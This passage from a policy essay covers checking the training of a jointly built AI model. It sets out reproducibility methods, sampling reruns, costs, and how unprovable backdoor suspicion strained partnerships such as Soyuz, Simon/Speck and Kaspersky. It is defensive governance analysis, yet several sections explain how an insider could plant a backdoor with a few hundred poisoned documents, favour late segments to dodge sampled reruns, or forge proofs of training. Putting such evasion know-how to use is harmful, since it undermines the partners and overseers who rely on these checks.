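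CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' method, avoids the rounding instead of fixing the order. In the earlier example, a computer with enough digits gets 1 in either order. The numbers in 4-bit training are so coarse that, in one test, the 24 binary digits a chip normally keeps were enough to calculate 99.2 per cent of the matrix results exactly. CertiSum quickly checks whether a result is certain to be exact and, if not, recalculates it by a slower method. It uses the slower method from the start for operations that would rarely pass the check.

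With this method, 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model gave identical weights on AMD and Nvidia accelerators. On three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, each step took 12 to 77 per cent longer, depending on the model and the size of the input. Two hundred steps are a tiny part of a real run, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work for months on thousands of chips.

If it does, a joint project could use it to check the chips as well as the training. Wrong results from a rigged Nvidia accelerator would differ from those of an untampered AMD one, so to avoid detection an attacker would have to rig both to make the same errors.

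### Finding the first wrong calculation

If two states run the same training and get different weights, at least one of them made a mistake or cheated. Verde, the procedure that Arun and colleagues built around RepOps, lets a referee find out who was wrong without repeating the whole run.

Say the run has 8,000 steps and each state saves a checkpoint every 400 steps. The referee compares the hashes and finds that the two runs agree at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800. Both states repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. The runs agree at step 2,500 and differ at step 2,520. The states repeat these 20 steps, sending a hash after each one, and the referee finds that the first difference appeared at step 2,517. Each state repeats only 420 steps, about 5 per cent of the run.

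A single step still contains many operations, so the states next send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation where the inputs match and the outputs don't, and repeats only that one. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so even a small member state could act as referee.

Verde gives the right answer as long as at least one of the parties that trained the model is honest, so a state that does its own run doesn't have to trust the others. But at least two parties have to do the entire training. The referee also can't tell whether a wrong calculation came from a faulty chip or a dishonest engineer.

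### Cheaper forms of proof and their weaknesses

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for training runs that don't repeat exactly. It was originally meant to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The trainer keeps regular checkpoints, a list of the data used at each step, hashes of that data and the training settings. The checker repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most, and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. The method needs no extra storage if the trainer already saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data.

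Jia and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers and argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as honest training. Later researchers found ways to make false proofs with little work, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The tolerance is also a problem for a joint project, because a small deliberate change might fit within it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) takes a different approach, which relies on a model's tendency to memorise text it has just trained on. The trainer shares checkpoints and a list of the data, and the checker tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the documents listed just before it. Nobody has to repeat the training, so the method takes fairly little compute. Arun and colleagues consider it narrow and say it lacks rigorous guarantees.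 It can provide evidence that the listed documents were used, but Donaghy and colleagues warn that it could miss a backdoor, since planting one may take only a few documents.

In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a way to control the rounding. Both the trainer and the checker calculate with more digits than they need and then round. Their results nearly always match, but they can differ when a value is close to a halfway point. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. In such cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way when repeating the calculation.

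Arun and colleagues report that training GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, took 20 to 40 per cent longer with this method and produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. A run of 100,000 steps would produce 1.8 terabytes, which is manageable. The method fails if the chips' results differ by more than the extra digits can absorb. Because it needs those digits, it also can't easily use the low-precision arithmetic that makes large runs affordable.

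A zero-knowledge proof that the declared calculation produced these weights would provide the strongest guarantee, and the checker could verify it quickly without repeating the training. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. They cite a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

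Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods in *Can Open Be Too Open?* and concluded that outsiders currently have no practical way to check that a frontier model's published weights came from its published data. They consider proof-of-learning too fragile and zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding, and note that exact repetition has worked only for models with about a billion weights. The members of a joint project are in a better position than these outsiders because they can require repeatable software in advance and keep every record a checker will need.

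### Rerunning 100 segments out of 1,000

The members don't have to repeat everything. They can divide the run into 1,000 segments, with a signed checkpoint at the end of each, and repeat 100 of them chosen at random. If an insider altered one segment, the chance that it is among the 100 is:

100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.10, or 10 per cent

If the insider altered ten segments, the chance of finding at least one is:

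1 − (900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent

For a 95 per cent chance of catching the tampering, the members would have to repeat about 260 segments if ten were altered and 950 if only one was.

An insider might need to tamper with only one segment. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, each segment contains 10 billion, which is easily enough to hold the 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, that Souly and colleagues used. They scattered theirs at random, however, and a backdoor planted early in one burst might fade during later training, so an insider would have some reason to prefer a late segment. The members could respond by repeating all of the last 50 segments and another 50 chosen from the remaining 950. They would then be certain to catch a change in the last 50, but would have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching a change to a single earlier segment.

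As with the circuit boards, the choice of segments must be unpredictable. The members should draw them only after everyone has a copy of all the hashes, and each state should contribute to the random draw.

They also need to check the beginning of the run. Jia and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether a model's starting weights were random. On average, it detected as few as seven steps of earlier training on one classifier and a single step on another. The test would not detect random numbers rigged in the way Goldwasser and colleagues described, so the project would still need a seed that every member contributed to. If the project starts from an existing model instead, it needs the same kind of evidence for how that model was made.

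### A perfect rerun can reproduce the backdoor

A set of 250 poisoned documents could arrive in one state's delivery and pass the filter. Every member would then sign the fingerprint of the full collection, and the project would train the model. If all seven states repeated the entire run on their own machines and got exactly the same weights, they would have shown that the declared data and code produced the model, but all their copies would contain the backdoor.

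The same thing happens if the project's approved code contains a hidden flaw, or if an insider slanted the instructions to raters and the members signed them, because the rerun uses whatever the project declared.

Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but say it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim seems too strong. An auditor can be certain which documents the model trained on, but nobody can read 400 billion tokens and work out everything a model will learn from them.

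A full rerun is still valuable because it will produce a mismatch if an insider fed in an undeclared batch, edited the weights by hand or swapped in another model. To plant a backdoor during training, an insider has to put the poisoned data in the official record, where the other members can look for it.

### Training a second model on independent data

To find poison in the declared data, the members could have a second team collect its own dataset and train another model on it. Documents an insider slipped into the first dataset would probably be missing from the second.

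The two sets of weights would not match, and the distance between them would not be evidence of tampering, since two honestly trained models with different random starts are also far apart. The members would have to compare the models' behaviour instead, which has the same limits as comparing small models trained without one state's data. A difference might have an innocent cause, and a backdoor would stay hidden unless the testers happened to use its trigger.

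The second model could also help testers examine the first model's internals. It would probably be a better starting point for Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison method than the public model they used, provided the same insiders had no access to the second model.

The two teams' work is hard to keep independent. Both would probably collect many of the same web pages, including any that an outsider had poisoned. A language with few speakers may not have enough text for two separate collections. If the second team reused the first team's filter, code or post-training examples, it could also copy whatever an insider had hidden in them.

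### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, is harder to repeat than pretraining. The model produces its own examples during training, so the members have no complete set to sign beforehand.

To repeat this training from the start, a checker has to get the model to write the same answers again. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that answers can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, even when the weights, prompt and software are the same and the model always chooses the most probable token. One different token can change the rest of the answer and therefore its score. A different score then changes the next update to the model, which writes all the later answers.

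Rounding also causes trouble in honest runs. Projects often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. According to Rhyner and colleagues, the model may then in effect be learning from answers written by a slightly different model. Engineers therefore have a reason to want exact repetition even when they don't suspect tampering. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) tests whether getting identical results on different numbers of chips would solve the problem. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison, one system for making generation repeatable added 22 to 63 per cent to the running time, and another took up to 2.1 times as long.

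The members could make the check easier by saving every answer and score during the original run. A checker could then treat them as ordinary training data and repeat the updates exactly. Repeating the updates would not show that the model wrote the answers, so an insider could still add forged ones to the log.

The checker can look for such additions by loading the checkpoint from that moment and calculating how probable each saved answer was. If the log contains a strange 20-word sentence and the model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing each word, the chance of it writing the whole sentence was 1 in 10⁶⁰, which no rounding error could explain. An insider might avoid detection by saving only real answers and leaving out the ones they disliked, so the log should number every attempt and include the failures.

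The checker can also rerun an automatic scoring program, but not a human rater's judgement. If the model used live websites during its tasks, the project would have to keep copies of the pages, because the originals may have changed. Open-1B stops at pretraining, so it doesn't show how well any of this would work.

### What a second run would cost

A 60-day run on 16,000 accelerators takes about 23 million accelerator-hours. The table shows how much computing the original run and the checks would need under each of three ways of making training repeatable. The slowdowns used in the table were measured on much smaller models and may not apply at this size.

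| Method | Original run | Rerun of 100 segments out of 1,000 | Full rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips in the same arrangement, 2% slower | 23.5 million hours | 2.4 million hours | 23.5 million hours |
| Exact sums on different makes of chip, taken as 40% slower | 32 million hours | 3.2 million hours | 32 million hours |
| Fixed order on almost any hardware, 5.2 times slower | 120 million hours | 12 million hours | 120 million hours |

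For comparison, the EFAI countries are studying whether to provide 100 million processor-hours a year. With the third method, the original run alone would use more than that. With the second, the project could do the original run and a complete rerun in the same year, but they would take almost two thirds of its computing time. Researchers waiting to use the machines would probably object.

Zingg and colleagues say that very few organisations could afford to retrain a large model, and most member states couldn't do it alone. They could share the work, but if each segment went to just one of the seven states at random, a state that had tampered with a segment would have a one in seven chance of checking it. If only one state is dishonest, giving each segment to two states ensures that an honest state checks it. Each state would then do two sevenths of a full run, or about 9 million hours with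 the second method. States without enough accelerators could act as referees.

Repeating only the later stages takes much less computing time. Fine-tuning on example answers is quick compared with pretraining, and it is the stage where an insider needs the fewest poisoned examples, so the project should probably repeat all of it. But this check reuses the pretrained model, including any backdoor already in it. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor was planted in pretraining and still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after clean post-training, so a perfect rerun of the later stages would have reproduced it.

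The members also can't rely on training a small model with the same data and code. That would test the data and code, and might reveal a strong slant or a bug, but it wouldn't show what happened during the real run. With a limited budget, they would do better to repeat the end of pretraining and all of the fine-tuning, then use the remaining money to repeat randomly chosen earlier segments.

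## What unprovable suspicion does to joint projects

If the members rerun part of the training, test the finished model and find nothing wrong, a government that already distrusted a partner will probably distrust it a little less, but it has no reason to stop altogether. How much its suspicion falls depends on how good the checks are and how suspicious it was to begin with.

### How the same evidence can divide two partners

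Say a member state thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a partner has tampered with the model. It runs a test that catches half of all tampering and never raises a false alarm, and the model passes. To see what this result is worth, imagine 1,000 projects in the same position. In 50 of them someone has tampered, and the test misses 25. The other 950 are honest and all pass. The chance that a model that passed contains tampering is therefore:

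25 ÷ (25 + 950) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 per cent

Now suppose that, instead of running a test, the members discover a fault, such as a gap in the training logs on a night when the loss jumped. They estimate that such a fault turns up in 60 per cent of sabotaged projects and, by accident, in 10 per cent of honest ones. Of the 1,000 imagined projects, 30 sabotaged and 95 honest ones would have it:

30 ÷ (30 + 95) = 0.24, or 24 per cent

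A second member has quarrelled with the same partner for years and started at 30 per cent. For this member, 300 of the 1,000 projects are sabotaged and 700 are honest, so the sum is:

180 ÷ (180 + 70) = 0.72, or 72 per cent

| Belief at the start | After a clean test | After the fault | After the fault and then a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 24% | 14% |
| 30% | 18% | 72% | 56% |

Before the fault, the two members' estimates of the probability that the partner was tampering with the model differed by 25 percentage points. After it, they differed by 48 points, although the members agree on the facts and neither has made a mistake. One thinks the partner is probably innocent and the other thinks it is probably guilty, and a clean test afterwards doesn't change either verdict.

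### The hole in Soyuz MS-09

In August 2018 the crew of the International Space Station traced a small air leak to a hole in Soyuz MS-09, a docked Russian spacecraft. The Soyuz had arrived in June carrying a Russian, a German and the NASA astronaut Serena Auñón-Chancellor.

Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that investigators had ruled out a tiny meteoroid as the cause of the hole and found traces of a drill. Smithsonian Magazine's *Russia Says Hole in International Space Station Was Drilled* quotes him as blaming "a faltering hand" and a specialist's error, though he said he rejected no theories. Russia built the spacecraft and ran the inquiry. Meyer (2018), writing in Fortune, cited a former employee of the manufacturer, Energia, who said a technician there had once accidentally drilled through a hull and hidden the hole with epoxy.

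On 12 August 2021 the Russian state news agency TASS published a different explanation. An unnamed space official claimed that Auñón-Chancellor had suffered a psychological crisis after a medical problem and drilled the hole so that she could go home early. Asia Times notes that the official gave no evidence. NASA's leaders rejected the story and defended her. According to the Space.com article *Russian space officials try to blame NASA astronaut for Soyuz air leak*, TASS was responding to American criticism of a dangerous incident involving Russia's new Nauka module.

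The official offered two arguments that someone had drilled the hole in space. TASS's *Hole in Soyuz MS-09 spacecraft drilled by someone unfamiliar with its design* (2021) describes eight marks, only one of which went right through, and says the drill seemed to have bounced, as it might if a weightless person had nothing to brace against. Roscosmos also argued that a spacecraft with a hole would have failed its vacuum test on the ground. Neither argument is conclusive, because an unsteady technician could leave similar marks, and a hole plugged with epoxy might hold air during a test and leak months later. In 2018 Rogozin himself had suggested that slips of the drill pointed to a specialist's mistake.

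*More Drill Hole ?????* (Cowing, 2021) drew attention to a November 2021 Ars Technica report that Russia was threatening an astronaut with criminal charges. Russian investigators said they had finished and sent their results to law enforcement. Snopes found no sign of any further action. Nobody could examine the damaged compartment again because it had burned up in December 2018, as that part of a Soyuz always does on the return to Earth.

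### Why the station partnership survived

The partnership outlasted the accusation. It also outlasted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the sanctions that followed.

Mutual dependence best explains why neither side left. When the crew found the hole, Americans had been able to reach the station only on Russian spacecraft since 2011. That was only part of the reason, because SpaceX was carrying American crews by the time TASS published its story. The station also needed both countries to keep running. Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept it in orbit, and American solar panels supplied most of the electricity. Leaving would have been expensive for either side, since neither could detach its half and operate it alone.

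The investigation probably helped much less. The country that had built the damaged spacecraft led it, and the partners carried on without ever agreeing on a cause.

A joint AI project would have weaker ties than this. During training, the members need one another's chips, data and money. Afterwards, any state with a copy of the weights can run the model without the others. The members therefore have the least reason to stay together just when they start to rely on the model and look for hidden behaviour in it.

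### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small, cheap devices, and later proposed them for an ISO standard. Only four national bodies replied to the first request for views. Russia and the United States were in favour, while Norway and Germany, both American allies, were against.

Many delegates objected that the NSA had not explained its design, particularly how it had chosen the number of rounds, the repeated scrambling steps that make a cipher hard to break. Extra rounds slow a cipher down but leave a margin in case someone finds a better attack. In 2017 the designers finally published a document in which they put the margins at around 30 per cent on average and never below 25. Delegates calculated from its figures that no version of Speck had a margin of more than about 18 per cent. The designers disputed this reading and refused to say whether the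 NSA knew of attacks that outsiders had not discovered.

In early 2017, 15 countries voted for the draft and 8 against, just short of the two thirds it needed, and 26 abstained. The next vote passed, 15 to 7, but the one after that fell short again, 14 to 8. At a meeting in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

The NSA's history at ISO had made the delegates suspicious. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report, traces their distrust largely to the documents that Snowden leaked. At one meeting, an NSA expert called Dual EC the "elephant in the room". A text on East Carolina University's website quotes the Belgian delegate Tomer Ashur: "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." Ashur found the Russians and Chinese more cooperative. Neal Ziring of the NSA replied that the NSA's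 two ciphers were good and that the agency had analysed them for several years. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers contained backdoors.

Nobody showed that they did. The working group said it cancelled the project because there wasn't enough confidence in the ciphers, and that this was not a judgement on their security. It also complained that the dispute was polarising delegates and spilling over into other projects. The United States stayed in ISO, so the damage to the partnership was limited.

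If the NSA was innocent, it could have done more to clear itself here than with Dual EC, by publishing its analysis and answering the questions. Since it didn't, it is hard to tell how many delegates feared a backdoor and how many only thought the security margins were too thin.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its code to inspection and still lost the American market. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to start removing its products within 90 days, and Congress then passed a wider ban on federal use.

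*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeal ruling that upheld the ban on Kaspersky products, recounts the department's three concerns: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has broad access to the computers it protects. The government argued that the ban was a precaution and not a punishment, and the court agreed. Kaspersky Lab said in its lawsuit that department officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

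Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Switzerland in 2018. According to ITVARNews' *Kaspersky expands its network of transparency centers* (2022), visitors can read the source code and rebuild it to check that the result matches the published programs. The British centre in Banbury had struggled to do this with Huawei's code. Kaspersky's 2024–2025 sustainability report lists 13 centres and more than $9.4 million spent on the initiative, with 67 visits but only seven completed product reviews.

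In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software to anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) bases the ban on what Russia could order the company to do, and its public text doesn't claim that a backdoor was found. It notes that Kaspersky did not dispute its duty to comply with requests from the FSB, the Russian security service. Engineers could design weaknesses into the source code. Without planting anything, the company could also withhold updates from chosen customers or tell Russian hackers which computers ran vulnerable programs. The department's detailed answers to the company's proposals are in a confidential appendix.

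Kaspersky (2024) replied that it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, and that the department had acted on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns". The company began closing its American operations that July, according to International Trade Insights.

Both sides had a point, since visitors to a transparency centre can learn what the software currently does, but the American government was worried about what Russia might order later. A joint project could offer somewhat more assurance than an antivirus company, because a finished model needn't change every day and the members can check that the servers still run the version they tested. After an audit of the model, each state would still have authority over its own engineers and any data centre on its territory.

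### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export rules. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. The statement described no specific flaw in the H20.

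The first ground was real. In May, Representative Bill Foster had proposed a bill to require such tracking and prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025). But a proposal to add a function to future chips is weak evidence that existing chips have it, and if anything suggests that the lawmakers thought existing chips lacked it. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

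The timing suggests a second motive. Washington had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*), and American and Chinese negotiators had met in Stockholm only days earlier (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). China may have wanted leverage in the talks or more customers for its own chip makers. It may also have been worried about backdoors, since a regulator has more reason to ask about a chip when companies can buy it again.

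A summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains, but Chinese officials reportedly urged companies in August 2025 to avoid the H20. The regulator could discourage sales without proving anything, while Nvidia would have found it very hard to prove that the chip had no hidden function.

### How much of the damage suspicion did

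Rivalry could explain much of what happened to Kaspersky and Nvidia. The United States officially classed Russia as a foreign adversary and banned Kaspersky's software two years into the war in Ukraine. Washington and Beijing had been fighting over AI chips since 2022. Each government might have pushed out its foreign supplier even if no one had mentioned backdoors. Kaspersky and Nvidia were also selling to customers, who can leave more easily than the co-owners of a project.

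Simon and Speck are better evidence of the effect of suspicion alone, because several of the objectors were American allies and no trade war or sanctions explain their votes. The NSA lost a standard because of suspicion, but the organisation didn't break up. The space station partnership also held, even though relations between the governments were far worse.

None of these four cases shows unproved suspicion alone destroying a joint project. This is only mildly reassuring, because all four became public, while a government that quietly stopped relying on a shared system would leave little trace. A member of a joint AI project could keep paying its share and attending meetings while its ministries used another model.

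### Why an accusation can pay

A member state might accuse a partner because it believes the charge, because it wants something, or both. Suppose an unproved accusation has a one in five chance of winning the accuser 10 million extra accelerator-hours. The expected gain is 2 million hours, and the accuser risks little if nobody can disprove the charge. A state could also use an accusation to delay a release it opposes, to get the servers moved to its own territory, or to distract attention from its own tampering.

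The accused state is in a weak position even if it is innocent. It can open its records, but the others may think it has removed incriminating entries. It can offer more tests, but a clean result from a test that catches half of all tampering only roughly halves a small suspicion. If the others initially put the chance of tampering at 30 per cent, it would take three clean, independent tests of this kind to bring that down to about 5 per cent. If the state refuses further tests to protect its secrets, its refusal looks like evidence against it.

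An outsider can exploit the difficulty of disproving tampering without touching the model. An anonymous post might falsely claim that one member has planted a trigger and give just enough detail to sound informed. The project's testers would search for the trigger and find nothing, but this would not disprove the claim, because they might also miss a real trigger. A post that took almost no effort to write could delay the project by several weeks.

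The members could make accusers pay for inquiries that find nothing, but this would discourage honest warnings, since an inquiry can easily miss a real backdoor. They would do better to require the accuser to hand over its evidence within a few days, and to agree that no accusation changes the allocation of computing time or votes during the inquiry.

### What researchers say about working with rivals

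*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks a partner could pose in four kinds of joint safety research. Someone with access to shared infrastructure could insert backdoors or misuse the computing power. Joint testing may require giving a partner privileged access to the models and test systems, which the partner could then compromise. Work on verification carries the subtler risk of a "verification backdoor" that lets a state pass a check while breaking the agreement. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its security.

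They judge verification methods and shared protocols to be easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and testing, though they don't think rivals should avoid the harder two. Rivals can write protocols without direct access to AI systems. Rivals can also develop verification tools in the open and reward anyone who finds a flaw, which makes it harder to keep a backdoor hidden.

Training a joint model would go well beyond anything they assessed. It would combine shared infrastructure with joint testing, the two areas they considered harder, and would also give the members access to the model. The members could at least start with the easier work of building and publishing their verification tools before training begins.

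Bucknall and colleagues also give examples of rivals who found it worthwhile to cooperate. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. The states agreed on these rights in advance, so a request to look inside an aircraft isn't an accusation.

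### Rules to agree before anything goes wrong

A joint project can likewise open an inquiry automatically after every serious fault, so that nobody has to accuse anyone to start one. International rules for air accidents work much like this. The country where the aircraft crashed usually leads the investigation, the countries that built and operated it take part, and the aim is to prevent another accident without assigning blame.

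A finding of no tampering is stronger evidence when the inquiry is independent. Suppose a member put the probability of tampering at 72 per cent after the fault. If an independent inquiry that would have exposed tampering half the time finds none, the member's estimate falls to 56 per cent. If the suspected state runs the inquiry and would have exposed its own tampering only one time in ten, the same finding lowers the estimate only to 70 per cent. It would therefore be worth accepting some delay to set up a panel of engineers from several states, led by a state that neither side suspects.

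The panel needs records that nobody can alter or throw away. Each state should receive copies of the logs as the project writes them, because asking for them after a fault may be too late. The project should also keep faulty parts and damaged files, unlike the Soyuz investigators, who lost the compartment.

Records of ordinary faults are just as useful. The members guessed earlier that the gap in the logs would occur in 10 per cent of honest projects. If past records show that the rate is 40 per cent, the suspicious member's estimate of the chance of tampering rises only from 30 to 39 per cent, and the trusting member's from 5 to 7. The members can use such a figure to settle the argument only if the project has kept count of its ordinary faults.

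The members also need a standard of proof. "More likely than not" would be a poor choice, because the fault in the example meets that standard for one member and fails it for another. It would be better to specify the evidence that justifies each step:

| What the members can show | What happens next | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| A serious fault that nobody can explain | The project freezes the logs and opens an inquiry | Nobody |
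| A rerun that two states agree doesn't match the signed record | Training returns to the last checkpoint that matches | Nobody yet |
| A backdoor that several national teams can trigger | The project stops the release and traces the source | Nobody yet |
| Records that tie one person to the change | That person loses access | The person |
| Proof that a government gave the order | The state loses its votes, and the others may leave without penalty | The state |

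The early steps are precautions, so they need less proof than a public accusation. The American court made a similar distinction when it accepted the Kaspersky ban as a protective measure. ISO's delegates didn't have to prove that the NSA's ciphers contained a backdoor before rejecting them, and a joint project could likewise refuse any data or code that a member supplies but won't explain.

The last row of the table may never apply. In the Dual EC and Crypto AG cases, the strongest evidence about a government's intentions came from leaks years later.

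Returning to an earlier checkpoint lets the members carry on without deciding who was responsible. Suppose a 60-day run has reached day 45 and the suspicious fault happened on day 30. Going back discards 15 days of training, a quarter of the planned computing time. This helps only if the tampering began after the checkpoint and the project also removes its cause. If the data was poisoned from the first day, the checkpoint is compromised too. The members should also limit how often one state can demand a return, because a state could otherwise stall the run by raising a new suspicion every month.

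Finally, the members should settle the terms of exit while they still trust one another. If a departing state can take the latest weights and stop paying at once, an accusation becomes an easy way to leave. If it has to leave with nothing, it may stay and keep its doubts to itself. As a compromise, a departing state could give six months' notice, pay its share until the current run ends, and receive a copy of the last checkpoint that every member approved before the dispute. Both sides should keep access to the logs for years afterwards, because better tests may reveal something the inquiry missed. EFAI's founders could still agree on such terms when they settle the licences for its models and weights.
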